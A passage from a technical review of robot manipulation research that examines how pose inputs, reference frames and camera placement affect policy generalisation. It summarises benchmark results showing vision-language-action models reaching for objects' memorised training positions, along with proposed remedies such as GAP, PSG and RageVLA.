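Suppose the arm starts at a height of 120 cm on one shelf and has to go down to 105 cm. On a lower shelf, it starts at 80 cm and has to go down to 65 cm. The absolute targets differ, but the episode-relative target is −15 cm both times. When the arm has reached 110 cm on the first shelf, the state-free target is −5 cm, while the episode-relative policy still outputs −15 cm and also receives as input that the arm has moved down by 10 cm. All three policies kept absolute values for the other arm joints, which don't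 depend on where along the rails the robot starts.

A trial earned one point each for grasping the bottle, turning it upright, setting its base on the shelf and releasing it without knocking it over. The trials at new positions also used new types of bottle.

| Encoding | Score out of 4, familiar positions | Score out of 4, new positions | Full success, familiar | Full success, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
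| Absolute | 0.75 | 0.00 | 5% | 0% |
| Episode-relative | 3.30 | 2.94 | 50% | 25% |
| State-free | 2.25 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |

Alvarez and colleagues assigned the absolute policy a score of 0 at new positions after stopping the test because its movements were dangerous. It had completed the task only once even at familiar positions, so its failure looks more like a lack of capability than a competent arm heading for the wrong place.

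The episode-relative policy had the best scores, but it finished the task in only half the trials at familiar positions and a quarter at new ones. Each encoding that got the full test had 36 trials, so the gap between 25 and 20 percent at new positions is about one bottle. The policy's lead at familiar positions is more convincing. Since each encoding changed both the input and the output, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

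Subtracting the starting position works here partly because the rails are straight. Moving along a rail by 10 cm always moves the arm by 10 cm, so the Jacobian for the rails is the same everywhere. Alvarez and colleagues warn that the method might not apply to other kinds of joint.

The robot's starting position also matters, because it is an anchor that stays fixed during the episode, like the landmark in Tag. Starting the arm at roughly the same place relative to each bottle helps, because distances from the start then match distances from the bottle. In the demonstrations that Alvarez and colleagues plot, the arm hardly moved sideways after the start, which suggests that it usually began lined up with its target. If the arm started at varying distances from the bottle, "go down 15 cm from the start" would become another unreliable positional rule.

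### Why training favours the pose

*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines how a policy comes to rely on the robot's pose. In the study, adding the pose to the images lowered success in all eight of the main simulated tasks, even though it gave the policies more information. The gripper always started in the same place, while the objects' positions varied.

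To find out when the pose hurt performance, they ran an images-only policy on a task of fitting two parts together and let a policy with images and pose take over for 10 time steps. Both policies received the same observations. The swap made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it noticeably lowered success when the motion had to change, such as when the arm had to locate the base or join the parts. At those moments the robot needs to see exactly where the object is.

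Lu and colleagues explain this through the training loss. In a simplified version of their policy, the images contribute a vector v and the pose a vector u, and the predicted action is

â = (u + v)W + b,

where W and b are learned weights. With the squared error L = ‖â − a‖², the signal that trains the visual part is

∂L/∂v = 2(â − a)Wᵀ.

The training signal is proportional to the remaining error, whichever input reduced it. If the pose alone cuts the error to a tenth, the visual part gets a signal a tenth as strong, even if it has learned nothing. The policy tends to learn to use the pose first because it is a short list of clean numbers. When a gripper closes, the reading for its opening changes clearly, while only a few pixels change in the image. The same preference for easily learned features appears in Lim, Kim and Moon's analysis of shortcuts in classifiers.

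Their remedy, Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), slows down learning from the pose. A program first divides each demonstration into stretches of consistent motion. A small network then estimates the probability ρ that each moment belongs to a transition between them. For the weights ω that process the pose, the usual update −η∇L, where η is the learning rate, becomes

−λ(1 − ρ)η∇L.

With their usual setting of λ = 0.3, the update is 3 percent of its normal size at a moment with ρ = 0.9 and 27 percent at one with ρ = 0.1. The adjustment applies only during the first half of training, so the policy can still learn to use its pose later.

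The table gives success rates for three of the tasks, the average over all eight, and the total for six tasks on real robots.

| Task | Images only | Images and pose | Images and pose, with GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 82.6% | 74.6% | 94.2% |
| Picking from a bin | 63.2% | 48.8% | 70.4% |
| Threading a pin through a hole | 43.6% | 33.2% | 53.0% |
| Average of eight simulated tasks | 72.6% | 62.8% | 80.7% |
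| Real robots, successes in 120 trials | 76 | 52 | 99 |

GAP also helped when objects started outside their training area. In the bin task, the success rate from these positions was 59 percent with images only, 32 percent with images and pose, and 67 percent with GAP. For Octo, a pretrained robot model, GAP raised the average success rate over four tasks from 73 to 90 percent, compared with 83 percent for images alone.

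A further test supports the claim that the pose had held back visual learning. Lu and colleagues froze the visual part of each trained policy and trained a new output network to choose actions from the visual features alone. In the assembly task with objects in new places, the success rate was 45 percent with features from ordinary training and 69 percent with features from GAP.

It is less clear how much the timing of the adjustment matters. The published algorithm scales each update by the average ρ of a batch of 128 training examples. If the examples come from random moments, most batches will have similar averages, and part of the benefit may come from slowing pose learning in general. But success in the assembly task was only 83 percent when people marked the transitions by hand, so how the method finds transitions makes some difference.

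### Remove the pose, re-reference it or rebalance training

The three main studies lead to different advice. Zhao and colleagues would remove the pose, Alvarez and colleagues would measure it from the start of the episode, and Lu and colleagues would keep it but limit its influence on training. Some of the disagreement comes from what they tested. Lu and colleagues moved the objects but kept the gripper's starting position and the height of the work surface fixed. On a raised table, even the correct poses are unlike any in training. A policy trained with GAP might make better use of visual information about the pen and still respond badly to an unfamiliar height reading.

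There is also evidence that policies need the pose for ordinary control. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) trained a policy without it on LIBERO. The policy predicted recorded demonstrations as accurately as one with pose, but often failed when controlling the robot. When the researchers restarted failed attempts from just before or during the grasp, the policy with pose succeeded in more than 90 percent of them, compared with 5.6 percent for the policy without it. These findings conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who reached 94.5 percent on LIBERO without pose. They used the much larger π₀, which may be better at estimating the arm's configuration from images.

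*ReViP* (2026) reports that hiding the pose from π₀ lowered its LIBERO score from 94.2 to 90.5 percent. It argues for keeping the pose, which helps a policy track its progress, but rebalancing it against the camera images. A study by a different group, *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of adding the pose to a similar model. On 45 simulated kitchen tasks, success was 54.6 percent without the pose and between 55.7 and 57.7 percent with it. Only the largest gain was clearly more than chance. On longer tasks, giving one version the last eight poses instead of only the current one raised success from 28.2 to 39.0 percent. Discarding the pose can therefore lower a policy's success rate, but these tests don't show what happens when a table or robot moves outside its training range.

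Another approach changes the training data instead of the inputs, so that the robot's starting pose no longer predicts where the object is. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, trained a simulated humanoid to pick up an apple with either hand. At first they used one starting pose when the apple was on the left and another when it was on the right, and the policy tended to choose a hand based on the starting pose. They then collected a similar number of demonstrations from eight starting poses, each with the apple on both sides. Average success over six test poses rose from 5.8 to 63.3 percent with a head camera, and from 14.2 to 72.5 percent with added wrist cameras.

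Even after this change, one test pose still made the robot reach with its right hand for apples on its left in 7 of 8 trials. Copying the angles of two right-arm joints from another pose reduced this to 0 of 4. Copying those angles in the other direction raised it from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7, while exchanging the angles of two other joints, as a control, had no such effect. This is weaker evidence about the pose reading than the height edit on the pen robot, because Jung and Park moved the arm itself, which also changed what the cameras saw, and because the control joints' angles differed much less between the poses.

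*GeoProp* (2026) keeps the pose but links it to the image. It calculates where the hand appears in the image and uses the pose to adjust the visual features there, so the policy processes the pose together with what is near the hand.

None of these studies compares removal, re-referencing and rebalancing on the same task. The pen experiment comes closest, because its height edit is a form of re-referencing. At 90 cm, with the ordinary wrist camera, the policy succeeded in 17 of 30 trials without its pose and in all 30 with its height measured from the table. Changing the reference may therefore work better than removing the pose when a robot can measure the height of its work surface. A robot that can't would have to get that information from its cameras.

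## Robot models that reach for where an object used to be

The pen-picking robot failed on tables of a different height because its policy relied on a reading of its own pose. A policy's weights can also encode an object's usual position, and the robot can then reach there without a pose reading. The best-studied examples are vision-language-action models (VLAs).

The vision-language model inside a VLA has already learned from images and text to connect words with what a picture shows. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually then train the model on large collections of robot demonstrations and fine-tune it on a smaller set for the tasks at hand. Developers hope that its knowledge of objects will carry over, so that a model that can find the soup in a photograph can also reach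 for the soup wherever it is placed.

### A test that nearly repeats the training

Researchers usually test VLAs on LIBERO, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table, with 50 human demonstrations of each. The standard evaluation uses four suites of ten tasks. In LIBERO-Object, the arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. In LIBERO-Spatial, the target is a bowl identified by its location. LIBERO-Goal has varied goals, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on the stove. LIBERO-10 has longer tasks.

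Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks, with the same instruction, objects, background and success criterion. The objects' starting positions differ too little to notice by eye. Many models score above 90 percent, but a policy that went to the soup's usual place, instead of to the soup itself, would also score that high.

LIBERO-PRO, an extended version of the LIBERO benchmark, changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. When the positions changed, the success rates of two leading models, OpenVLA and π₀, fell to zero. The newer π₀.₅ still succeeded in 38 percent of LIBERO-Goal trials.

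Zhou and colleagues also moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π₀ failed completely beyond 0.2 units, while π₀.₅ still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. The paper doesn't define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, found from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so the limits are about 14 and 28 cm.

In another test, Zhou and colleagues asked for the salad dressing after removing it from the scene. The arm still went to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When a can of soup was in the bottle's place, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the arm's path.

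Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized action sequences and layouts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a later benchmark, describes similar behaviour but cautions that such behaviour doesn't establish that memorization is the cause. An arm might return to a familiar place because the model can't find the named object, doesn't use the instruction, or associates the instruction with the old place.

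Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual evaluation code for changed tasks gives the policy the old instruction while checking for the new goal, so these scores need to be interpreted with particular care. In an independent re-evaluation they cite, supplying the new instruction raised π₀.₅'s success on these tests from 4 to 26 percent.

### What sends the arm to the old place?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, designed two tests to separate these explanations. They ran six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm was heading even if it later dropped the object.

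The first test swaps the positions of the requested object and another object but keeps the instruction the same. If the task is to fetch the soup, for example, the butter might take the soup's place. If the arm then grasps the butter, the test can't show whether it is responding to the scene, which looks much like the one in the soup demonstrations, or to the word "soup", which was always paired with that place in training.

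The second test leaves the scene alone and requests a different object. Suppose the scene comes from the soup task, and the new request is for milk. The milk is on the table, but not where it stood in the demonstrations of the milk task. The arm now has three possible destinations:

- the soup's place, if the scene determines where it goes
- the place where the milk stood in its own demonstrations, if the instruction does
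- the milk itself, if the model locates the named object in the image.

Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. Both are location proxies, but they depend on different cues. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each place. Each test had 100 episodes for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA and 200 for the others.

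| Model | Swap: old place | Swap: moved object | New request: scene's usual place | New request: requested object's old place | New request: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π₀-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π₀ | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π₀.₅ | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

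Five of the models looked alike in the swap test but differed when given the new request. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and, in most episodes, SmolVLA followed the scene. The three π models responded to the instruction by going to the place associated with the requested name in training.

Differences in training may explain part of this. The OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA versions in this experiment had been fine-tuned for LIBERO-Object, where a model can identify the task from the scene without the instruction, while π₀ and π₀.₅ have one version each that covers all four suites. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

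### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π₀.₅ was the only model that sometimes reached the moved object, so Zhang and colleagues looked inside it. Like the other π models, it divides its input into tokens, which represent small patches of the camera images and pieces of the instruction. Further tokens represent the actions it is about to produce. Through attention, each token gathers information from others, with more weight on some than on others.

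In π₀.₅, the tokens for an object's name gave the image patches showing that object about 6.4 times the average attention weight, even after the object had moved. When the instruction named a different object, the same patches got only 1.3 times the average. In π₀, the patches got 0.8 times the average when the instruction named the object they showed, so the name tokens didn't pick out the moved object. π₀ had already lost this ability before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO, but the vision-language model that both were built from still had it.

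π₀.₅ therefore contained information about where the object was, yet the arm usually went elsewhere. To find out whether this information affected the arm, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction influences the actions:

- In the route through the image, image tokens gather information from the instruction, and action tokens then gather it from the image tokens.
- In the direct route, action tokens gather information from the instruction itself.

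Blocking a route means setting the relevant attention weights to zero throughout the network, without changing the images, the instruction or the trained weights. If the model did not use the object's location in the image, blocking the first route would not reduce reaches to the moved object. If the direct route were making the arm reach for the object's old position, blocking that route would increase reaches to the moved object.

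Both routes proved to matter. The table shows the results for 200 episodes with swapped objects.

| π₀.₅ | Closed on moved object | Closed at old place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both blocked | 4 | 86 | 8 |

In two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested object where another task's target had stood in training, so an arm could reach it by going to a familiar place. Zhang and colleagues exclude those successes from the first column, which is why the arm completed 81 tasks but has only 64 counted reaches.

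In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. In a separate set of 250 episodes, with the route through the image blocked instead, it reached the object 213 times. Either route is usually enough when the object is in its usual place, so training does little to favour the one that would still work if the object were moved.

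Zhang and colleagues also tested what information the direct route carries by giving the action tokens one object's instruction and the image tokens another's. In the orange juice task, the gripper went to the other object's old place in 16 of 50 episodes when the action tokens received that object's instruction, and never when they received the orange juice instruction or none.

The two routes do not cleanly separate looking from remembering because, as Zhang and colleagues note, information from the instruction may also draw the arm to an old place after passing through the image tokens. With both routes blocked, no instruction reached the action tokens, but the gripper still closed at one of the suite's two usual target places in 160 of 200 episodes, apparently because the images alone were enough to trigger a familiar movement.

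π₀ also responded differently from π₀.₅. Blocking its direct route left the gripper closing at the old place in 198 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this from 197 to 126, mostly by sending the arm to the other usual place. The memory of old places therefore doesn't depend on the same route in every model.

### Why changing the frame would not be enough

None of these models receives a list of object coordinates. Zhang and colleagues describe the inputs of π₀.₅ as two camera images and an instruction, while Singh and Kanjilal also list the hand's pose for the same released model. But the pose couldn't explain the result of the new-request test, because it gives only the hand's position and the test changed only the words of the instruction. The link between the milk's name and where it stood in training must therefore be in the model's weights.

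The model can also reach that place without coordinates. If the arm always starts from the same pose, "30 cm forward, 10 cm left, then down" always leads to the same spot. Relative actions, which helped the pen-picking robot, can still reproduce a memorized path in that case.

Even if a designer replaced the camera images with each object's displacement from the gripper, the model could still learn to make a fixed movement whenever it received the word "soup", because the soup starts at nearly the same displacement in every LIBERO demonstration. The basket rarely moves, so the model could use its displacement to track how far along the path the gripper was, much as visible walls revealed location in the grid games.

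The invariance proof by Derstroff and colleagues doesn't rule out this shortcut. It covers scenes in which everything shifts together, whereas moving only the soup changes its position relative to the basket and the rest of the table. The observations before and after the move differ in any frame, but the choice of frame doesn't ensure that the policy responds correctly to the difference, so the demonstrations would still have to train it to do so.

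### Correcting the model while it runs

Zhang and colleagues used the two blocked versions of π₀.₅ to build a correction that needs no further training. Like a diffusion policy, π₀.₅ refines random numbers into its next ten actions, which takes ten steps. At each step, the network calculates a velocity v, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment. Comparing v with the velocity from a blocked version shows what the blocked route contributes:

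v_g = v − v(route through the image blocked)

v_d = v − v(direct route blocked)

The method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), then replaces v with

v + a·v_g − b·v_d,

where a = 5 and b = 1. This strengthens the contribution of the route through the image and removes that of the direct route. For v_g, PSG blocks only the main camera's access to the object names.

Suppose positive velocities point towards the moved object and negative ones towards its old place. The full model gives v = −2. Blocking the route through the image gives −3, so that route contributes v_g = +1. Blocking the direct route gives +1, so that route contributes v_d = −3. Adding 5v_g to v and subtracting v_d gives a corrected velocity of −2 + 5 × 1 − (−3) = 6, which points towards the object.

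Across all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with swapped objects, PSG raised task success from 16.6 to 40.8 percent, and the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the target from 22.0 to 52.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues chose a and b partly using episodes that also appear in this test. On episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the ones used to choose a and b, success rose from 13.9 to 28.2 percent. On ordinary LIBERO, success fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 percent.

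Strengthening the influence of the whole instruction doesn't have the same effect. An earlier method, CAG, does this by comparing the model's output with and without the instruction. When the soup had moved, CAG reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 in 50 episodes, because it strengthened the shortcut along with the useful information. The gripper usually closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

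PSG can only strengthen what the model already has. With PSG, the model never completed the tasks with the salad dressing, barbecue sauce, ketchup or tomato sauce. For the barbecue sauce, the attention from the name didn't single out the bottle, and PSG added no reaches. π₀ has this problem generally, and PSG produced 6 reaches and no successes in 500 episodes. Reaching the object isn't always enough to complete the task, either. With PSG, the arm always went to the orange juice but completed the task only 14 percent of the time.

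Distance remains a problem too. In a separate test with LIBERO-Object items at a range of new places, the counts of correct reaches were:

| Distance moved | Episodes | π₀.₅ | π₀.₅ with PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 200 | 179 | 196 |
| 20 to 30 cm | 143 | 16 | 67 |
| Over 30 cm | 246 | 0 | 17 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that π₀.₅ uses vision mainly to adjust a movement near its end. The action tokens attended more to the target when the gripper was close to it, especially in the wrist camera's images. An arm heading for the object's old position could therefore still correct its path if the object is nearby, but miss it if it is further away. This would explain why the success rate of a model that has memorized a position falls gradually as the object is moved further from that position.

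### Giving the policy object positions, and moving the objects

Singh and Kanjilal changed both the input and the training data. Their policy, RageVLA, has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π₀.₅. One part detects objects in the main camera's image and lists each object's type, orientation and position, with a typical position error of under 3 mm. The part that chooses actions receives this list, a summary of the main image, a compact description of the wrist camera's view, a summary of the instruction, and the hand's pose.

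The positions in the list are in the world frame. On its own, this input would make it easy to learn "go to this spot", as the Atari and maze agents did, but RageVLA's training data made that rule useless. Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 successful demonstrations from LIBERO's human ones, moving and turning the objects and furniture in each. They also transferred tasks to other rooms and tables and reworded the instructions.

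To adapt a demonstration to a new layout, they keep the hand's movement fixed relative to the object it is handling. If Tₒ is the object's original pose, T̃ₒ its new pose and Tₑ the hand's original pose, the hand's new pose is

T̃ₑ = T̃ₒ Tₒ⁻¹ Tₑ.

The product Tₒ⁻¹Tₑ is the hand's pose relative to the object, and multiplying by T̃ₒ converts it back to the world frame. The method therefore uses an object-centred frame to create the data, even though the policy receives world-frame positions. A simulator replays each new demonstration, and the method keeps only those that complete the task.

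Singh and Kanjilal checked whether the policy used the list by giving each object's listed position to another object and leaving the camera images unchanged. Success on LIBERO-Object fell from 96.5 to 21.5 percent in the original layouts and from 96.5 to 3 percent with swapped objects. A policy that only replayed old movements would have been unaffected, at least in the original layouts.

The policy also got location information from sources other than the list. Without the list, its success rate stayed at 96.5 percent in the original layouts but fell to 69 percent with swapped objects. Singh and Kanjilal attribute the remaining success to the image summary and the wrist camera. The gap between the two layouts suggests that the policy may still have favoured familiar places when it had less information, although few of its training layouts matched the originals.

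They also repeated the graded displacement test with RageVLA and π₀.₅, moving the target along either axis of the tabletop. The table shows success rates over 200 episodes at each distance.

| Distance | RageVLA, first axis | π₀.₅, first axis | RageVLA, second axis | π₀.₅, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 98% | 91% | 99.5% | 92% |
| 14 cm | 88% | 59.5% | 94% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 90.5% | 39.5% | 83.5% | 18.5% |
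| 28 cm | 86.5% | 10.5% | 49.5% | 7% |
| 35 cm | 44.5% | 0% | 26% | 0% |

At 35 cm, half of the episodes were impossible, for example because the target was out of reach or the benchmark had moved the basket off the table. In the remaining episodes, RageVLA succeeded 83 percent of the time along the first axis and 52 percent along the second, while π₀.₅ still scored zero.

This comparison doesn't show how much the object list contributed, because π₀.₅ had trained on LIBERO's original demonstrations and RageVLA on the rearranged ones. Singh and Kanjilal acknowledge that they didn't test the list and the rearranged data separately. They argue that each needs the other, because a policy doesn't need the listed positions if the layout never varies, and without the list it has to work out the variation from pixels. Training π₀.₅ on the rearranged demonstrations would have been a useful comparison.

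RageVLA also relies on information that a real robot may lack. The simulator supplied exact labels for training the object detector, which recognizes only LIBERO's objects, and the camera's position was known. Tsagkas and colleagues supply location without such labels, by giving their policy a heatmap of how well each image patch matches the target's name. An unmodified vision-language model calculates the heatmap. They designed this method to apply a learned skill to new objects, which is a different test from moving a familiar one.

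### Scores in late 2026

The best policies no longer fail almost completely when objects are moved, as in 2025, but their success still drops sharply. Zhang and colleagues report the following success rates. The LIBERO-PRO column averages the position tests for the Object, Goal and Spatial suites. The last column shows results on the layout test from LIBERO-Plus, another extension of LIBERO. RSS is a version of π₀.₅ that its developers retrained to follow instructions more reliably.

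| Policy | Ordinary LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO, position | LIBERO-Plus, layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 5.8% | 73.2% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 7.5% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 9.4% | 72.6% |
| π₀-FAST | 85.5% | 11.2% | 74.3% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.7% | 31.7% | 85.8% |
| π₀.₅ with PSG | 95.2% | 44.7% | 82.5% |
| RSS | 96.6% | 46.1% | 85.4% |

The larger of two RageVLA versions scored 96 percent on LIBERO-PRO's position test for Object, 62 percent for Spatial, 43 percent for LIBERO-10 and 38 percent for Goal. Its average is about 60 percent, compared with 21 percent for π₀.₅ on the benchmark's public leaderboard, though π₀.₅ also scored 38 percent on Goal. Singh and Kanjilal note that ASPIRE, which has a language model write and debug a program for each task, comes close to full success on the position and task tests with its strongest model. ASPIRE uses depth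 measurements and its own test layouts, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

Results also depend heavily on how the objects move. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on eight tasks. When the target was in a new pose from the start, π₀.₅ averaged 73 percent across the four suites, far above its LIBERO-PRO scores, while π₀ averaged only 3 percent. When the target moved after the arm had started, π₀.₅ fell to 50 percent and OpenVLA-OFT fell from 36 percent to 5 percent. A policy that had located the object correctly at the start still had to notice the later move and change its path.

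## Tasks in which an agent-centred view leaves out needed information

Measuring everything from the agent helped in most of the experiments so far, because it removed information that policies would otherwise misuse. But some tasks need that information. In others, the right action depends on how two things other than the agent are related, and measuring from the agent obscures this. Agent-centred frames also allow some new shortcuts.

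### Judging what another agent can see

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) compares the two frames on a task adapted from an experiment with chimpanzees. In the original experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee got more food when a dominant one couldn't see some of it. In the simulation, the learning agent shares a grid with a piece of food and a stationary dominant agent. The learning agent gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant agent can't see, loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent can see, and loses 0.1 per step. Each agent sees only what is in front of it.

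The researchers first used a task that required no movement, training a network to tell from the starting layout whether the dominant agent could see the food. With the world-frame view, the network was right more than 90 percent of the time after 4 passes through the training data, and nearly always after 20. With the agent-centred view, it was right only about 83 percent of the time after 20 passes.

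A likely reason is that the learning agent's position doesn't affect the answer. The food and the dominant agent always start in the same 5 by 5 area, so there are 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 ways to place them and choose the dominant agent's heading. In the world frame, they always appear in the same 25 cells of the input, but in the agent-centred frame they also shift with the learning agent's starting row, so the network has to learn the same relation at 11 different offsets. The learning agent is therefore a poor choice of centre for this question, as the distractor was in Tag.

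The ranking reversed when the agent had to walk to the food. Labash and colleagues combined each view with either compass moves, such as "north", or body-relative moves, such as "forward", and trained each combination for 20 million steps. Only the agent-centred view with body-relative moves worked well. These agents ate the food in 93 percent of the games where they should have and avoided it in 99 percent of the rest. Agents with the world-frame view and compass moves scored 78 and 96 percent, and those with the world-frame view and body-relative moves did about as well. The agent-centred view with compass moves was apparently the worst. Those agents ate the permitted food only 33 percent of the time, although the paper's text gives this figure for a different combination.

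That last combination has the mismatch described earlier between egocentric inputs and compass moves. The agent could have kept track of its heading, since it always started facing east and its network had memory, but it evidently didn't learn to do this reliably.

Knowing whether the dominant agent could see the food wasn't enough to solve the task. Labash and colleagues could read this information from the internal activity of three of the four types of agent, but only one type performed well. The task also suited the agent-centred view because the food was in sight from the start. The researchers compare this to walking towards a visible building, where a map would probably only complicate matters.

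### Three frames for simulated crowds

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared absolute, relative and egocentric observations for simulated pedestrians in four scenarios:

- Circle: 12 pedestrians start on a circle and cross to the opposite side.
- Corridor: 50 pedestrians walk through a corridor in both directions.
- Crossing: 50 pedestrians use two corridors that meet at a right angle.
- Random: 20 pedestrians have random starting points and goals, with small obstacles in the way.

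The researchers rewarded pedestrians for reaching the goal at a comfortable speed and penalised collisions and delay. As a second measure, they estimated the pedestrians' energy use. A person walking at v metres per second uses about 2.23 + 1.26v² joules per second for each kilogram of body mass. Dividing by v gives the energy per metre, 2.23/v + 1.26v, which is lowest at √(2.23/1.26), or 1.33 metres per second. Low energy use isn't always a good sign, because with a very large collision penalty, most pedestrians stood still and used the least energy of all.

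In a first round on a smaller circle, the researchers tried 150 sets of training settings for each of 12 combinations of frame and control, and compared the best five. Reward was highest with egocentric observations, and the best combination paired them with polar control of velocity. But with Cartesian control of velocity, pedestrians used the least energy when they had absolute observations.

Egocentric or relative observations were usually the most energy-efficient across the four scenarios. In the random scenario, however, absolute observations with Cartesian velocity control beat every other combination. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the goal in this scenario can lie in any direction, while pedestrians in the other scenarios mostly walk forward. The control method may matter more than the observation frame here, because Cartesian velocity control lets a pedestrian set off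 in any direction without turning first.

Every pedestrian also received its absolute position, which was probably useful. The walls never moved, so the many pedestrians without a wall sensor could work out from their coordinates how close a wall was. Adding a wall sensor helped in the crossing scenario but helped little overall.

### What a camera on the hand can and can't see

For robot arms, choosing a frame often means choosing where to put the camera. A camera on the hand moves with it, while a fixed camera gives a world-frame view of the table. Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, first compared the two views on grasping tasks in which the hand camera showed enough to succeed.

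A real robot learned from 360 demonstrations to pick up a sponge, using one camera or the other. In both cases the policy also received the hand's position relative to the robot's base. The table gives average success rates, with 20 trials for each individual change.

| Change after training | Hand camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Table 2.5 or 5 cm higher or lower | 70% | 26% |
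| New distracting objects | 52% | 23% |
| New table textures | 28% | 8% |

The two policies performed equally well until the setup changed. With the table raised by 5 cm, the hand-camera policy succeeded in 65 percent of trials and the fixed-camera policy in none. Some of the hand-camera policy's remaining failures may come from the position reading, which caused the pen-picking robot's failures at new table heights. The hand camera also did better in simulated experiments with a cube, where reinforcement learning averaged 95 percent success with the hand camera and 47 percent with the fixed one across the same three kinds of change.

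Hsu and colleagues then chose six simulated tasks that differed in how much the hand camera showed. In the tasks with a handle or a button, that object stayed well in view. In those with a ball or a peg, much of the goal net or the box with the hole left the camera's view as the hand approached the ball or peg. In the two hardest tasks, the target started to the left or right of the gripper with equal probability and was completely outside the hand camera's view. The researchers then tested the trained agents with objects outside the region used in training.

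In the first four tasks, agents with only the hand camera generalized better than agents with only the fixed camera. In the two hardest tasks, the hand-camera agents did worse both in training and at test. Some learned to "zoom out" by moving the hand until the camera showed more of the scene. An agent with no camera, given only its hand's position and gripper opening, learned to always move to the same side, which can be the best rule available when the observation doesn't show which way to go.

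With both cameras, the agent solved the two hardest tasks more reliably but generalized less well in the easier ones, with a clear drop in the button and ordinary peg tasks. The fixed camera again let the agent learn features specific to the training layouts.

### Limiting information from the fixed camera

The researchers' remedy was to keep both cameras but make information from the fixed one costly, with a method called a variational information bottleneck. Normally, an encoder turns each picture into a list of features. With the bottleneck, the encoder instead outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each feature, and the rest of the network receives a random number drawn from that bell curve. Training adds a penalty for each feature,

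½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

multiplied by a weight β. The penalty is zero if μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every picture, but then the feature is pure noise. To signal which side the target is on, the encoder could use μ = −2 for left and μ = 2 for right, with σ = 0.5. This costs ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 2.3. The network therefore learns to use information from the fixed camera only if it improves the critic's estimates by more than it costs. The actor uses the same features, so the limit applies to it too.

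The table gives average success across the six tasks with objects in new places.

| Cameras | Success |
|---|---|
| Hand only | 69.6% |
| Fixed only | 55.6% |
| Both | 67.4% |
| Both, bottleneck on the fixed camera | 84.4% |
| Both, bottleneck on each | 51.8% |
| Both, fixed camera's features pulled towards the hand camera's | 70.3% |
| Two fixed cameras, bottleneck on one | 40.6% |

Limiting the fixed camera gave better results than using both cameras without a bottleneck in every task except pressing the handle, where the two were about equal. The last row shows that the gain depended on the hand camera as well as the bottleneck. Results were poor when both cameras were limited, partly because training never converged in the hardest peg task.

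The bottleneck penalizes useful information as well as shortcuts, so it works best when the agent needs little from the fixed camera, such as whether to go left or right. It also needs tuning, and Hsu and colleagues chose β using a separate sample of layouts from the test region. A designer could do this only with some idea of what will change. The scores average the three highest success rates in each run, so they are all somewhat optimistic.

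### When the camera is the anchor

A camera can also move independently of the arm that does the work. *Observer-Actor* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses two robot arms, an observer and an actor. Before each attempt, the observer photographs the scene from three places, reconstructs it in three dimensions, and moves its camera to a viewpoint like those in the demonstrations. The camera therefore ends up in a different place when the object moves.

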